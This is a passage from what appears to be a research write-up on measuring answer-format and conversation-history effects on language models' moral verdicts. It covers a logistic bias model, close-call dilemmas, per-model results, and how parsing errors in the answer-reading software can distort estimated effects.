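Here σ converts log-odds into a probability, θ is how strongly the model favors the act, and m is how far the answer format shifts the verdict, with the sign depending on whether the format favors or disfavors the act. The parameter s sets how gradually the verdict changes as θ changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), switching from a format that disfavors the act to one that favors it raises the probability of endorsement from 27% to 73%. If the model clearly favors the act (θ = 0.8), the same switch raises it only from 95% to 99%.

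A small average effect can therefore mean that a model is robust or that the cases were easy for it. GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no bias from the answer word, although 17 of 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, so it was probably robust. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and the formula suggests it had two large, hidden biases in opposite directions. The same reasoning applies to earlier cases, so studies should report how many of their dilemmas are close calls for each model.

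The software that reads the answers can introduce errors too. Temkit's first program recognized "no" more easily than "yes", and correcting it raised the estimated effect of conversation history from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations. The corrected program still couldn't read about 7% of answers. Depending on what those answers would have been, the effect could be as small as 0.03 or as large as 0.32. A study of earlier cases should therefore report how many answers it couldn't read in each condition, since a history that only makes a model more hesitant could otherwise appear to change its verdicts.
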